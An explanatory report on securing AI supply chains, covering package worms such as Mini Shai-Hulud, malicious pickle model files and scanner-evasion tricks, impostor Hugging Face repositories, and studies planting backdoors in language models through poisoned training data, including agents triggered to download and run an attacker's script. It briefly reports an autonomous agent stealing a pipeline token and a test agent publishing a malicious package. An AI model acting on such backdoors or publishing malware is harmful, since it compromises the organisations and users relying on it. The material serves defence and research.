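# Securing AI supply chains and reporting AI security incidents across borders

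## What an AI supply chain is and who is responsible for it

An AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that go into building and running an AI system. Very few organisations produce all of these themselves. A company that offers its customers an AI assistant usually gets the model from one firm, much of the software from volunteers, and the computing power from a cloud company. An attacker who breaks into any of these suppliers can compromise the company's product and the products of everyone else who uses the same component. Supply-chain security means preventing such compromises and limiting how far they spread. When prevention fails, laws in several jurisdictions require some of the parties to report the incident to an authority, and sometimes to their customers, within a fixed time.

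*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identified about 9,700 organisations by starting from 36 large model developers and searching news reports and company announcements for their business relationships. The map misses private deals and is densest around the big model companies, so the real network is presumably larger. "Chain" is a slightly misleading word for a large network whose links form loops as well as lines, since data from an application's users often goes back to improve the underlying model. Suppliers are "upstream" of the organisations they supply, which are "downstream", and the same company can be both.

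### The components, followed through one chatbot

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their accounts. It downloads a free model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The bank needs all six kinds of component named in guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025): training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed the guidance, and its current version dates from March 2026.

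Its training data comes in at least two layers. The model's developer gathered the first, mostly text from the web, long before the bank was involved. The bank adds the second, transcripts of past customer conversations, in a shorter round of training called fine-tuning. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) also counts as data whatever the system looks up while it runs. By that definition, the bank's fee schedule and its customers' account records are part of the supply chain too.

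The model itself is a set of learned numbers, called weights, stored in files that anyone with access can copy, alter or steal. The bank downloads these files from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, the main public store for such models. People fine-tune or compress a developer's model and upload the result, which others then modify and upload in turn. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models at least two such steps away from an original. A bank that picks one of these may depend on three organisations for a single file.

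A model's weights need software to load them, pass in the customer's question, look up the account and return an answer. Developers write little of this software from scratch. They download packages of reusable code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript), and each package pulls in others. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together cover every job from collecting data to serving answers. These projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and on 11,508 once indirect dependencies are included. For every line of code an operator chooses, dependencies bring in nearly four more. A bank that only fine-tunes and serves a model would need just part of that set, but it would still be running a great deal of code that nobody at the bank had picked.

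New versions of all this code come out of build pipelines, the automated systems that test, assemble and publish software. A pipeline needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove its identity to other systems. One pipeline may hold credentials for a package registry, a model store and the live servers. This access makes pipelines attractive to intruders, but pipelines get relatively little attention.

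The bank's infrastructure and hardware are rented servers fitted with GPUs, the chips that run most large models. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, most of the risks here are the same as for any computer system, but the drivers and built-in software of AI chips add some others. The third-party services are those the chatbot calls over the internet while it runs, such as a filter for abusive messages or a translation service. Each of these services has its own supply chain.

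### Basic security terms

Security specialists classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. The bank loses it if the chatbot reveals one customer's balance to another, or if a thief copies the fine-tuned weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its data without authority. It is lost if an intruder changes the model so that it gives customers a fraudster's account number. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An outage at the cloud company can make the chatbot unavailable even if nobody has attacked it.

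A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. The term "incident" applies only once harm has occurred. A publicly reported vulnerability normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of a year and a serial number, so that a supplier in Korea and a customer in Canada can be sure they mean the same flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers discover or use before the supplier has a fix, so called because the supplier has had zero days to prepare one.

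### How it differs from an ordinary software supply chain

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has argued that AI is software, that its flaws should get CVE numbers like any others, and that suppliers should list models and data among a product's components. This is clearly right for most of the bank's chatbot. For example, an ordinary update fixes a flaw in the package that loads the weights. The argument is harder to apply to the weights themselves.

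A conventional program follows instructions that one person wrote and another can read. If the bank's website applies the wrong transfer limit, a programmer finds the line and corrects it. If its chatbot keeps steering customers towards one savings account, there is no such line to correct, because the behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that training adjusted until the outputs fitted the data. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from "trained" ones, whose behaviour nobody can work out by inspecting the contents.

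An outsider also cannot check a model by building it again. With some ordinary software, an outsider can recompile the published source code and compare the result bit for bit with the supplier's file, and a mismatch reveals tampering. A mismatch between models is not evidence of tampering, because two training runs of the same model give different weights even without it. The order in which GPUs carry out their calculations varies, and tiny rounding differences accumulate over millions of steps.

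Faults are also harder to notice. A missing software package tends to produce an error message. But if the bank changes the component that searches its help pages and forgets to rebuild the index, the chatbot still answers fluently, but from less relevant pages, and the dashboard shows normal response times. The bank may not notice the fault until complaints rise.

Tracing a known fault forward to the models it affects is also hard. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of some five billion captioned pictures used to train several popular image generators, contained over a thousand items of child sexual abuse material. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where they could. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to everything built from it, so no one could automatically list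 those models.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker may use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Deleting the poisoned examples from the dataset does not repair a model that has already learned from them, and they are hard to find before training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples and found that a backdoor sometimes failed to form. The same examples produced a reliable backdoor once they were mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A reviewer who judges examples one at a time can therefore underestimate their combined effect on a model. The European standards body ETSI warns in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) that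 poisoned data is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all.

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without retraining the model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights directly, and reports that it outperformed rival defences against six attacks on two families of models, with little loss of the models' abilities. But the paper recommends this kind of editing for cases where the defender has information about the trigger, and a bank with a suspicious download usually has none. The bank could instead fine-tune the model further on clean data, but *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the earlier evidence on this approach as mixed, with some backdoors surviving both fine-tuning and safety training. The remaining option is to train the model again on data that someone has good reason to trust, and for a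 large model only the original developer is likely to have the data and the computing power.

So the bank may have to wait for a fix that never arrives. ETSI requires developers to keep contingency plans for when they cannot provide an update. CSET's *Securing AI*, an older analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that fixes would be slow and imperfect and that responsibility would shift from vendors to users. In an announcement from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, its scientist Apostol Vassilev similarly argued that nobody can patch a language model and expect it to stay safe, so defenders have to keep searching for weaknesses.

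### The parties, and what each can see and control

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, distinguishes between providers, which develop and supply AI models or systems, and deployers, which use them in their own operations. In practice, at least five kinds of party matter to the bank, and each has only a partial view.

| Party | In the bank's case | What it sees and controls | What it usually cannot see |
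|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Websites, dataset compilers, labelling firms | The records it creates, labels or stores | Which models train on them |
| Model provider | The developer of the original model | The choice of training data, the training run, the published weights | What downloaders change, and what they connect the model to |
| Model-hosting platform | The site the bank downloads from | The stored files, the accounts that upload them, any scans for malware | How the weights came about, and what the model does after download |
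| Cloud host | The company that rents out the servers | The machines, the network, the walls between customers | Whether the bank's model behaves as it should |
| Deployer | The bank | The choice of model, the fine-tuning data, access to accounts, conversation logs | The original training data, and security inside its suppliers |

No party in the table knows both how the model was made and what it is doing now, so a later investigation needs several of them to talk to one another.

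The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, proposes that every component should have exactly one accountable party. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) applies this to a customer chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats planted text as an instruction. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud company is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate. The application's developer should have checked the inputs and kept the chatbot away from the personal data, while the deploying organisation should have classified that data, decided what the chatbot could reach and prepared a response plan. Our bank built its own application, so it has the responsibilities of both the developer and the deploying organisation.

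A customer's responsibilities depend on what it buys. With a finished product such as ChatGPT, the vendor runs nearly everything, and the customer looks after its own data and its rules of use. An organisation that runs its own model on rented machines takes on CoSAI's heaviest set of duties, covering every layer. The bank's free download therefore leaves it with more responsibility, but the file stays the same until the bank replaces it, whereas a vendor can change a hosted model without asking.

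The rule of one accountable party works well for things with clear boundaries, like a server or an access right. It works less well for weights that two organisations have trained in turn. A backdoor in the bank's model may have come from the original developer or from the bank's own fine-tuning data. Based on the result of Clarke and colleagues, it could even result from a combination of two sources, with poisoned examples from a purchased dataset taking effect only because the bank mixed them with its own clean examples.

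Official role definitions also overlap. ETSI distinguishes developers, system operators and data custodians, and notes that developers can be providers under the AI Act, while system operators can be deployers, or also providers if they change the system. The trade publication AI News gives the example of a financial firm that fine-tunes an open model to detect fraud, which makes it both developer and system operator. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) treats organisations that only offer or sell models, without developing or deploying them, as probably outside its scope, and refers them to the government's codes on software and company governance. On a plain reading, this excludes a site that only hosts other people's models.

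Contracts can close some of these gaps. Sheh and Geappen describe a hospital buying a chatbot for its doctors. The system normally uses a specialised medical model but switches to a general one, without notice, when the first is unavailable. The hospital can insist on a visible warning only if it has asked for the list of models and knows that two are involved. Sheh and Geappen observe that end-users tend to carry the most risk while being the least informed. The bank should also ask for the list of models behind any outside service that its chatbot calls.

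### Guidance, standards and law

"Best practice" in this field comes from three kinds of text, and they differ in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

Joint government guidance, such as the eight-country document, is non-binding advice. The UK government's Code is also voluntary as a whole, although it often uses the word "shall", which it defines as indicating a requirement.

A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed through a formal procedure, precise enough for an auditor to test against. It is also voluntary by default, but gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislator refers to it. Only law binds everyone within its scope, and it is backed by penalties. CoSAI distinguishes the roles of three texts: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (guidance) sets out the outcomes to aim for, ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard) covers how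 to run a management system for AI, and the AI Act (law) sets which obligations apply at each level of risk.

Guidelines can develop into formal standards. British and American agencies published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, and the UK's Code built on them in January 2025. ETSI turned the material into a technical specification that April and a full European Standard in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies could still lawfully disregard it unless a contract or statute required them to follow it.

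No single body sets a worldwide rule, and the UK government acknowledges that international frameworks do not agree on the stages of an AI system's life. Yet the components cross borders freely. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of leading open language models by March 2026, including 1.15 billion of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. Automated systems inflate such totals by downloading the same file repeatedly, but other measures of use also show Chinese models in the lead. A European bank can easily end up running a Chinese model on an American company's servers. The eight countries behind the joint guidance are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, so it does not include China or any EU member.

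## Attacks through software packages and developer tools

On public registries such as npm and PyPI, only a package's maintainers can publish new versions, and the registry identifies them by a credential. Someone who steals that credential can publish a malicious version under a name that thousands of organisations already trust.

Installing a package can run code. An npm package can specify commands that run before or after installation, and Python executes certain files in installed packages every time it starts. Malware in these commands or files runs with the permissions of whoever installed the package, even if they never use the package.

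The malware typically searches a developer's laptop or a build pipeline for cloud keys, passwords and the tokens that developers use to publish packages, and sends copies to the attacker. The attacker can use a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of the victim's packages, which infect the machines that install them. Malware that carries out all of these steps without human help is a worm. Automated builds can also speed up infection. If a bank's pipeline fetches the newest version of every package whenever it builds the bank's chatbot, it can install a malicious release minutes after publication.

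### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway, a program that gives an application one connection to many model providers and holds the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, attackers published a malicious version to PyPI, followed by another 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. The malicious code in the first version ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM. The second version added a file that Python runs at startup, so the code ran whenever Python started, even if no application loaded LiteLLM.

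The attackers had come in through Trivy, a free security scanner from the company Aqua Security. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the sequence back to late February, when an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured pipeline at Trivy and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder kept some access. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used this access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service, so that anyone who requested one of those versions got malicious code.

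LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own pipeline to look for security problems. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons why this went so badly. The pipeline did not require a specific version of Trivy, all of its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanner could read.

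Engineers discovered the malware because a bug made it start so many processes that machines ran out of memory and crashed. They traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the release would probably have stayed available for much longer than 40 minutes.

The security company CloudSEK estimates that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines were potentially exposed, but warns that these are not counts of confirmed victims. LiteLLM accounts for less of this exposure than most headlines suggested. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations in the data and found that 95% appeared before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions did not yet exist. Most of the exposure must therefore have come through Trivy. SOCRadar also describes the 434,000 items as captured files, not pipelines.

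SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 GB of compressed data. A broker later advertised over 150 GB of data stolen in the campaign on the messaging service Telegram. In July, the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warned that the group's affiliates would probably keep using stolen credentials long after the original break-ins.

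### Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026

Shai-Hulud is a worm that first spread through npm in September 2025. TeamPCP's version, Mini Shai-Hulud, can move between npm and PyPI. Its largest wave began on 11 May 2026 with TanStack, a family of free packages for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises TanStack's review, reports 84 malicious versions published in six minutes.

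The attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's packages without stealing a password or token from a maintainer. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and TanStack's pipeline automatically ran some checks on such proposals. A weakness in its settings let the attackers' proposal write to a cache of files that the release pipeline later reused. When the release pipeline loaded those files, the attackers' code ran inside it and read a newly issued publishing token from the machine's memory. The malicious versions therefore came from TanStack's real pipeline and had valid build records.

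The worm then spread to packages from other companies, including the French AI developer Mistral AI. The trade publication SC Media reports that the wave affected more than 170 packages. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says that the worm reached one developer's device and that malicious versions of the company's npm and PyPI packages were then published. Each set was available for two to four hours. The nine npm versions failed because they called a file that did not exist. The PyPI version worked on Linux machines, where it collected credentials as soon as a program loaded the package.

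Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that TeamPCP offered to sell what it described as about 5 GB of the company's internal source code for $25,000. Both accounts could be true, since developers often have a lot of source code on their laptops.

### Recovery at OpenAI and Grafana Labs

The TanStack malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware copied a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories those employees had access to. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

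OpenAI isolated the devices and the employees' accounts, ended active sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It also temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm. Substantial work remained because the repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. A signing certificate lets a computer check which company a program comes from. A thief with OpenAI's certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT.

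So OpenAI had to get new certificates and re-sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Only Mac users had to do anything. OpenAI told them on 13 May to update their apps by 12 June, when it would revoke the old certificate and macOS would start blocking new downloads and launches of apps signed with it.

Revoking the possibly stolen certificate immediately, rather than after a month, could have stopped people from opening genuine OpenAI apps. In the meantime OpenAI relied on notarisation, an Apple check that an app must pass before macOS will open it without a warning. OpenAI worked with platform companies to block new notarisations under the old certificate, and reviewed past ones for apps it had not signed itself. It also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. OpenAI was replacing its macOS certificates for the second time in about two months. The earlier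 replacement followed the compromise of Axios, another npm package. The Hacker News attributes that compromise to a North Korean group.

The same worm hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, harder. The company replaced its credentials on 11 May, the day the malware ran on its build machines, and believed it had replaced them all. It had missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). On 14 May an attacker used that credential to start copying all of the company's code repositories, and a ransom demand followed the next day. Grafana Labs refused to pay. Late on 17 May it replaced or suspended the last credential that the attackers might have reached, and its engineers then spent weeks checking code and permissions. Mandiant, the security firm that audited the case, found no altered code in what customers receive.

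### Miasma, ChainDrop and Tensorlake

In May, people claiming to belong to TeamPCP published the worm's source code and invited others to adapt it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Any outbreak since then could therefore be someone else's work.

The FBI describes Miasma as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud that also tampers with configuration files. SC Media reported that in June Miasma put backdoors into 32 of Red Hat's packages for cloud services, and that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. ChainDrop followed on 4 August. Its operators took over the account of one maintainer, whose storage package keyv had more than 600 million downloads in a month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*.

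Tensorlake sells a cloud platform that runs developers' AI agents, and the code those agents write, in isolated environments. On 8 October, researchers found malware in version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's npm package, about 11 minutes after its publication. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the package averaged about 12,000 downloads a week. The platform's isolation did not protect against the malware because the malware ran during installation, and developers install the package on their own machines and build servers, outside the isolated environments.

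The Tensorlake malware also makes it risky to follow the usual advice to revoke stolen credentials at once. It can monitor a stolen GitHub token and, under some conditions, erase the user's home directory if someone revokes the token. The law firm Mishcon de Reya therefore advises victims to isolate the infected machine and remove the monitoring component before revoking the token, and to issue new credentials from a clean computer.

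### Why attackers target AI companies

AI gateways are an obvious target because they hold many keys. CloudSEK notes that a gateway or agent may have credentials for models, databases, cloud services and internal tools. But the stolen data suggests that TeamPCP wanted more than AI keys, and the group seems to have taken whatever the build machines held. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, compared with Amazon cloud keys from 321 and general login tokens from 1,001.

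Malware can hide in AI coding assistants, which read project files, run commands and often work with the developer's permissions. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that the May worm added itself to the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's editor VS Code, so it ran again each time the developer opened either program. Deleting the infected package would not have removed it. Miasma abused the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor in a similar way.

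Attackers also target tools built around AI coding assistants. In April, they compromised Automagik Genie, a program for running AI coding agents (SC Media, *Namastex npm packages compromised in 'CanisterWorm' supply chain attack*, 2026). Agents can also cause such incidents themselves. An Anthropic test agent published a malicious package to PyPI.

Agent plug-ins give attackers another route. Many connect an agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. LiteLLM lists MCP servers and agent frameworks among the software that could have pulled in its malicious versions automatically.

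Finally, access to AI models is easy to resell. Each request to a large model costs money, and the provider bills the victim for requests made with a stolen key. Business Standard reports that thieves sell this access at a steep discount through intermediaries called "transfer stations". Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the practice "token jacking" and has seen companies lose millions of dollars before they noticed. AI developers' accounts are especially useful to thieves because employers often give these accounts high spending limits and permission to create new keys.

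### Pinning, isolation and short-lived credentials

Pinning a package means naming the exact version a project will accept, so that the project cannot install a new release automatically. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, pinned its dependencies, and customers who used the image were unaffected.

However, a version number is not always enough. In the Trivy attack, the code changed while the version labels stayed the same. The FBI therefore recommends pinning the add-ons in GitHub build pipelines to a hash, a fingerprint calculated from their contents. If someone changes the code, the hash changes too, and the old pin will not fetch the new code.

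Isolated builds limit what a malicious package can reach once it is running. After the attack, LiteLLM began to split its pipeline into separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner would have no access to publishing credentials. Caches have to be separated too, as TanStack discovered.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but they cannot protect a pipeline that an attacker already controls. LiteLLM planned to replace its permanent PyPI credentials with short-lived ones that the registry issues for each release. TanStack already had such an arrangement with npm, and the attackers got around it by running code inside the pipeline when it received a token. That token was of little use to them afterwards, whereas a stolen permanent credential works until someone revokes it.

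### Waiting before installing a new release

Even a project that pins every package version has to update sometimes, and it may then pick a malicious release. Many organisations now refuse any version less than a set number of days old. The FBI suggests seven days as an example.

Researchers detected the malicious Tensorlake release after about 11 minutes, and npm removed it before an organisation with a seven-day waiting rule would have considered it. At 12,000 downloads a week, about 13 would fall within those 11 minutes, though downloads are uneven and some people may have installed the package between its detection and its removal.

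More popular packages have far more downloads to lose in the same time. SOCRadar puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day, or roughly 94,000 in 40 minutes. (SOCRadar's own estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of installs looks too high, especially as many of those downloads would have been of older, pinned versions.)

A one-day wait would also have kept out the LiteLLM, TanStack and Mistral releases. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher noticed the TanStack compromise within 20 to 26 minutes, and that npm removed the files the same evening. OpenAI was introducing a waiting period when the worm arrived, but its two affected devices did not yet have the new settings, which the company says would have prevented the download.

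A waiting period depends on somebody else finding the malware first. The LiteLLM malware was found only after machines that had installed the release crashed. If every organisation waited a week, researchers and automated scanners would have to do most of the detection, and an attacker could write malware that did nothing suspicious for eight days. A waiting period based on version numbers would not have stopped the Trivy attack, because the affected versions were already old.

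The main objection is that a rule against new releases also delays urgent security patches. In June 2026, for example, researchers reported a separate flaw, CVE-2026-48710, that let attackers bypass the login and run commands on a LiteLLM gateway. An organisation that applied a strict seven-day rule to the fix would have left its gateway open for an extra week while attackers could read about the flaw.

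Practitioners who delay installing new releases usually make exceptions for security fixes. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, applies its waiting period to routine updates but not to security updates. The package installer pnpm lets a team exempt packages by name. An exception should depend on a published advisory for a known flaw, since an attacker can easily label a malicious release an urgent fix. It should also cover only the version the advisory names, and someone should review the changes before installing it.

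## Attacks through models and datasets

Model and dataset files can do as much damage as software packages, even though they look more like documents than like code that will run on a developer's machine. When the bank downloads a model for its chatbot, the file may contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it. An impostor may have uploaded the file under a name that resembles the real developer's or used to belong to the real developer. Even a file that contains only weights from the right developer may have a backdoor in those weights.

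People often confuse these dangers, partly because one attack can combine them. An impostor's upload does little harm unless it carries malicious code or a backdoor. But each danger needs its own defence. A malware scanner looks for code and does not examine what a model has learned. Checking who published a file exposes an impostor, but does not detect poisoned data that an honest developer may have unknowingly used in training.

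### Files that run code when loaded

Most of the trouble comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. Some of these instructions import and call Python functions. Legitimate models need them to put their parts back together, but an attacker can use them to call the function that passes commands to the operating system. The bank's server would then run the attacker's command when it loaded the chatbot's model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that security experts have warned about pickle since 2011, and that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control.

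SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights. It has no instructions for calling functions, so loading a file does not run an attacker's code. GGUF, a popular format for language models, also limits a file to data in a predefined layout. Both formats can still store poisoned weights, so neither protects against a backdoor.

Newer models seem to be moving away from pickle. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so its figure leaves out the older models that many organisations still run. Developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file next to the new one.

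A user who has to open a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6. But the loader also blocks some harmless models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15%) contained at least one model that it could not load. Some libraries, including the language-processing library flair, avoid this problem by turning the protection off. One flair model has been downloaded over a million times.

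People who use such libraries have to rely on scanners, which inspect the file before anyone loads it. Most scanners compare the functions that a file imports with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This causes many false alarms, because harmless models sometimes need a function that an attacker could also use. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. In their survey of Hugging Face, only 21 of 8,859 scanned pickle files were labelled "unsafe", but about a third carried a "caution" label, which makes that warning easy to ignore.

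Scanners also miss attacks. PyTorch can open a pickle file inside certain archives where a scanner does not check for one. Another trick uses a table in which Python lists functions by number. The malicious file assigns a number in the table to a dangerous function, then calls the function by that number. The function's name never appears as an import, and the scanner ModelScan flagged none of the test files that used this trick.

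Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, works through the instructions without running the dangerous ones, then determines what each function is for. It caught all 92 malicious models in the test set and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the same team built the test set, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt.

Datasets need similar care, and a malicious dataset played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Repositories can also contain ordinary scripts alongside the weights, and a safe weight format doesn't protect against malicious code in those scripts.

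### Impostors and abandoned names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version at the top of Hugging Face's trending list, under the account name Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the impostor copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

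The script first printed fake training output to look like a normal model loader. A function whose name suggested a file-integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository, so even a careful scan of the uploaded files would not have revealed what the victim's computer would run. The final program collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows, and the script failed silently on Macs and Linux machines.

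The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown and may be small. HiddenLayer also found six repositories, uploaded under another account on 24 April, with nearly the same malicious loader. Their names referred to popular model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

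Hugging Face removed the fake. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake's files on Windows to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and to replace every credential stored there. Until then, they should not log in to anything from that machine. Changing passwords would not be enough, because a stolen login cookie can let a thief into an account without a password or a second login step.

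A user could have avoided this fake by checking the account name, but that check fails when an attacker takes over a name that used to be genuine. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's own name, and when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), written for Unit 42, describes how an attacker can then re-create both the account and the model. If the bank's software requests that model by name, it downloads the attacker's version.

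If the original owner deleted its account without transferring its models, the download fails until somebody takes the name, and the bank may notice. The change is much harder to spot after a company takeover. The old owner transfers its models to the new one, and Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so downloads keep working. If the old owner then deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the bank receives the attacker's model without any interruption.

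Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned models of this kind in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each platform, they registered one of the old account names, uploaded a model with hidden code and deployed it, which gave them access to the machine running it. On Google's platform, that machine was an isolated environment with limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now checks its catalogue daily and blocks models whose owners have disappeared, but Saraf and Balassiano still considered the underlying problem unsolved in September 2025.

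As with software packages, the bank can pin the model to a hash, so that the download fails if an attacker has taken over the name. For an important system, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model once and then keeping a copy in the organisation's own storage. A digital signature can also help, because it ties the file to its publisher's key and not just to an account name.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

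Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The larger models trained on proportionally more text, and each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

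Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to make the finished model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

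Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more for the bank. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. So the bank cannot make a few hundred poisoned transcripts harmless by adding more clean ones.

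The well-known figure of 250 comes from a very simple attack that makes a model produce gibberish, which is easier to learn than, say, sending money to the wrong account. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed up on both points. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. One trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file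 path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on that company's machines.

The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the text poisoned. The largest agent, when given the file-path trigger and 32 attempts at each request, issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare characters worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5% for the largest model. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as change notes, that stated the rule as a fact. These are also harder to filter out than fake conversations because they have no distinctive format.

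However, 0.1% of this training text was about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the success rate was 1.4%. Hu and colleagues therefore show that a dangerous backdoor can survive later training, but not that a few hundred documents are enough to plant one.

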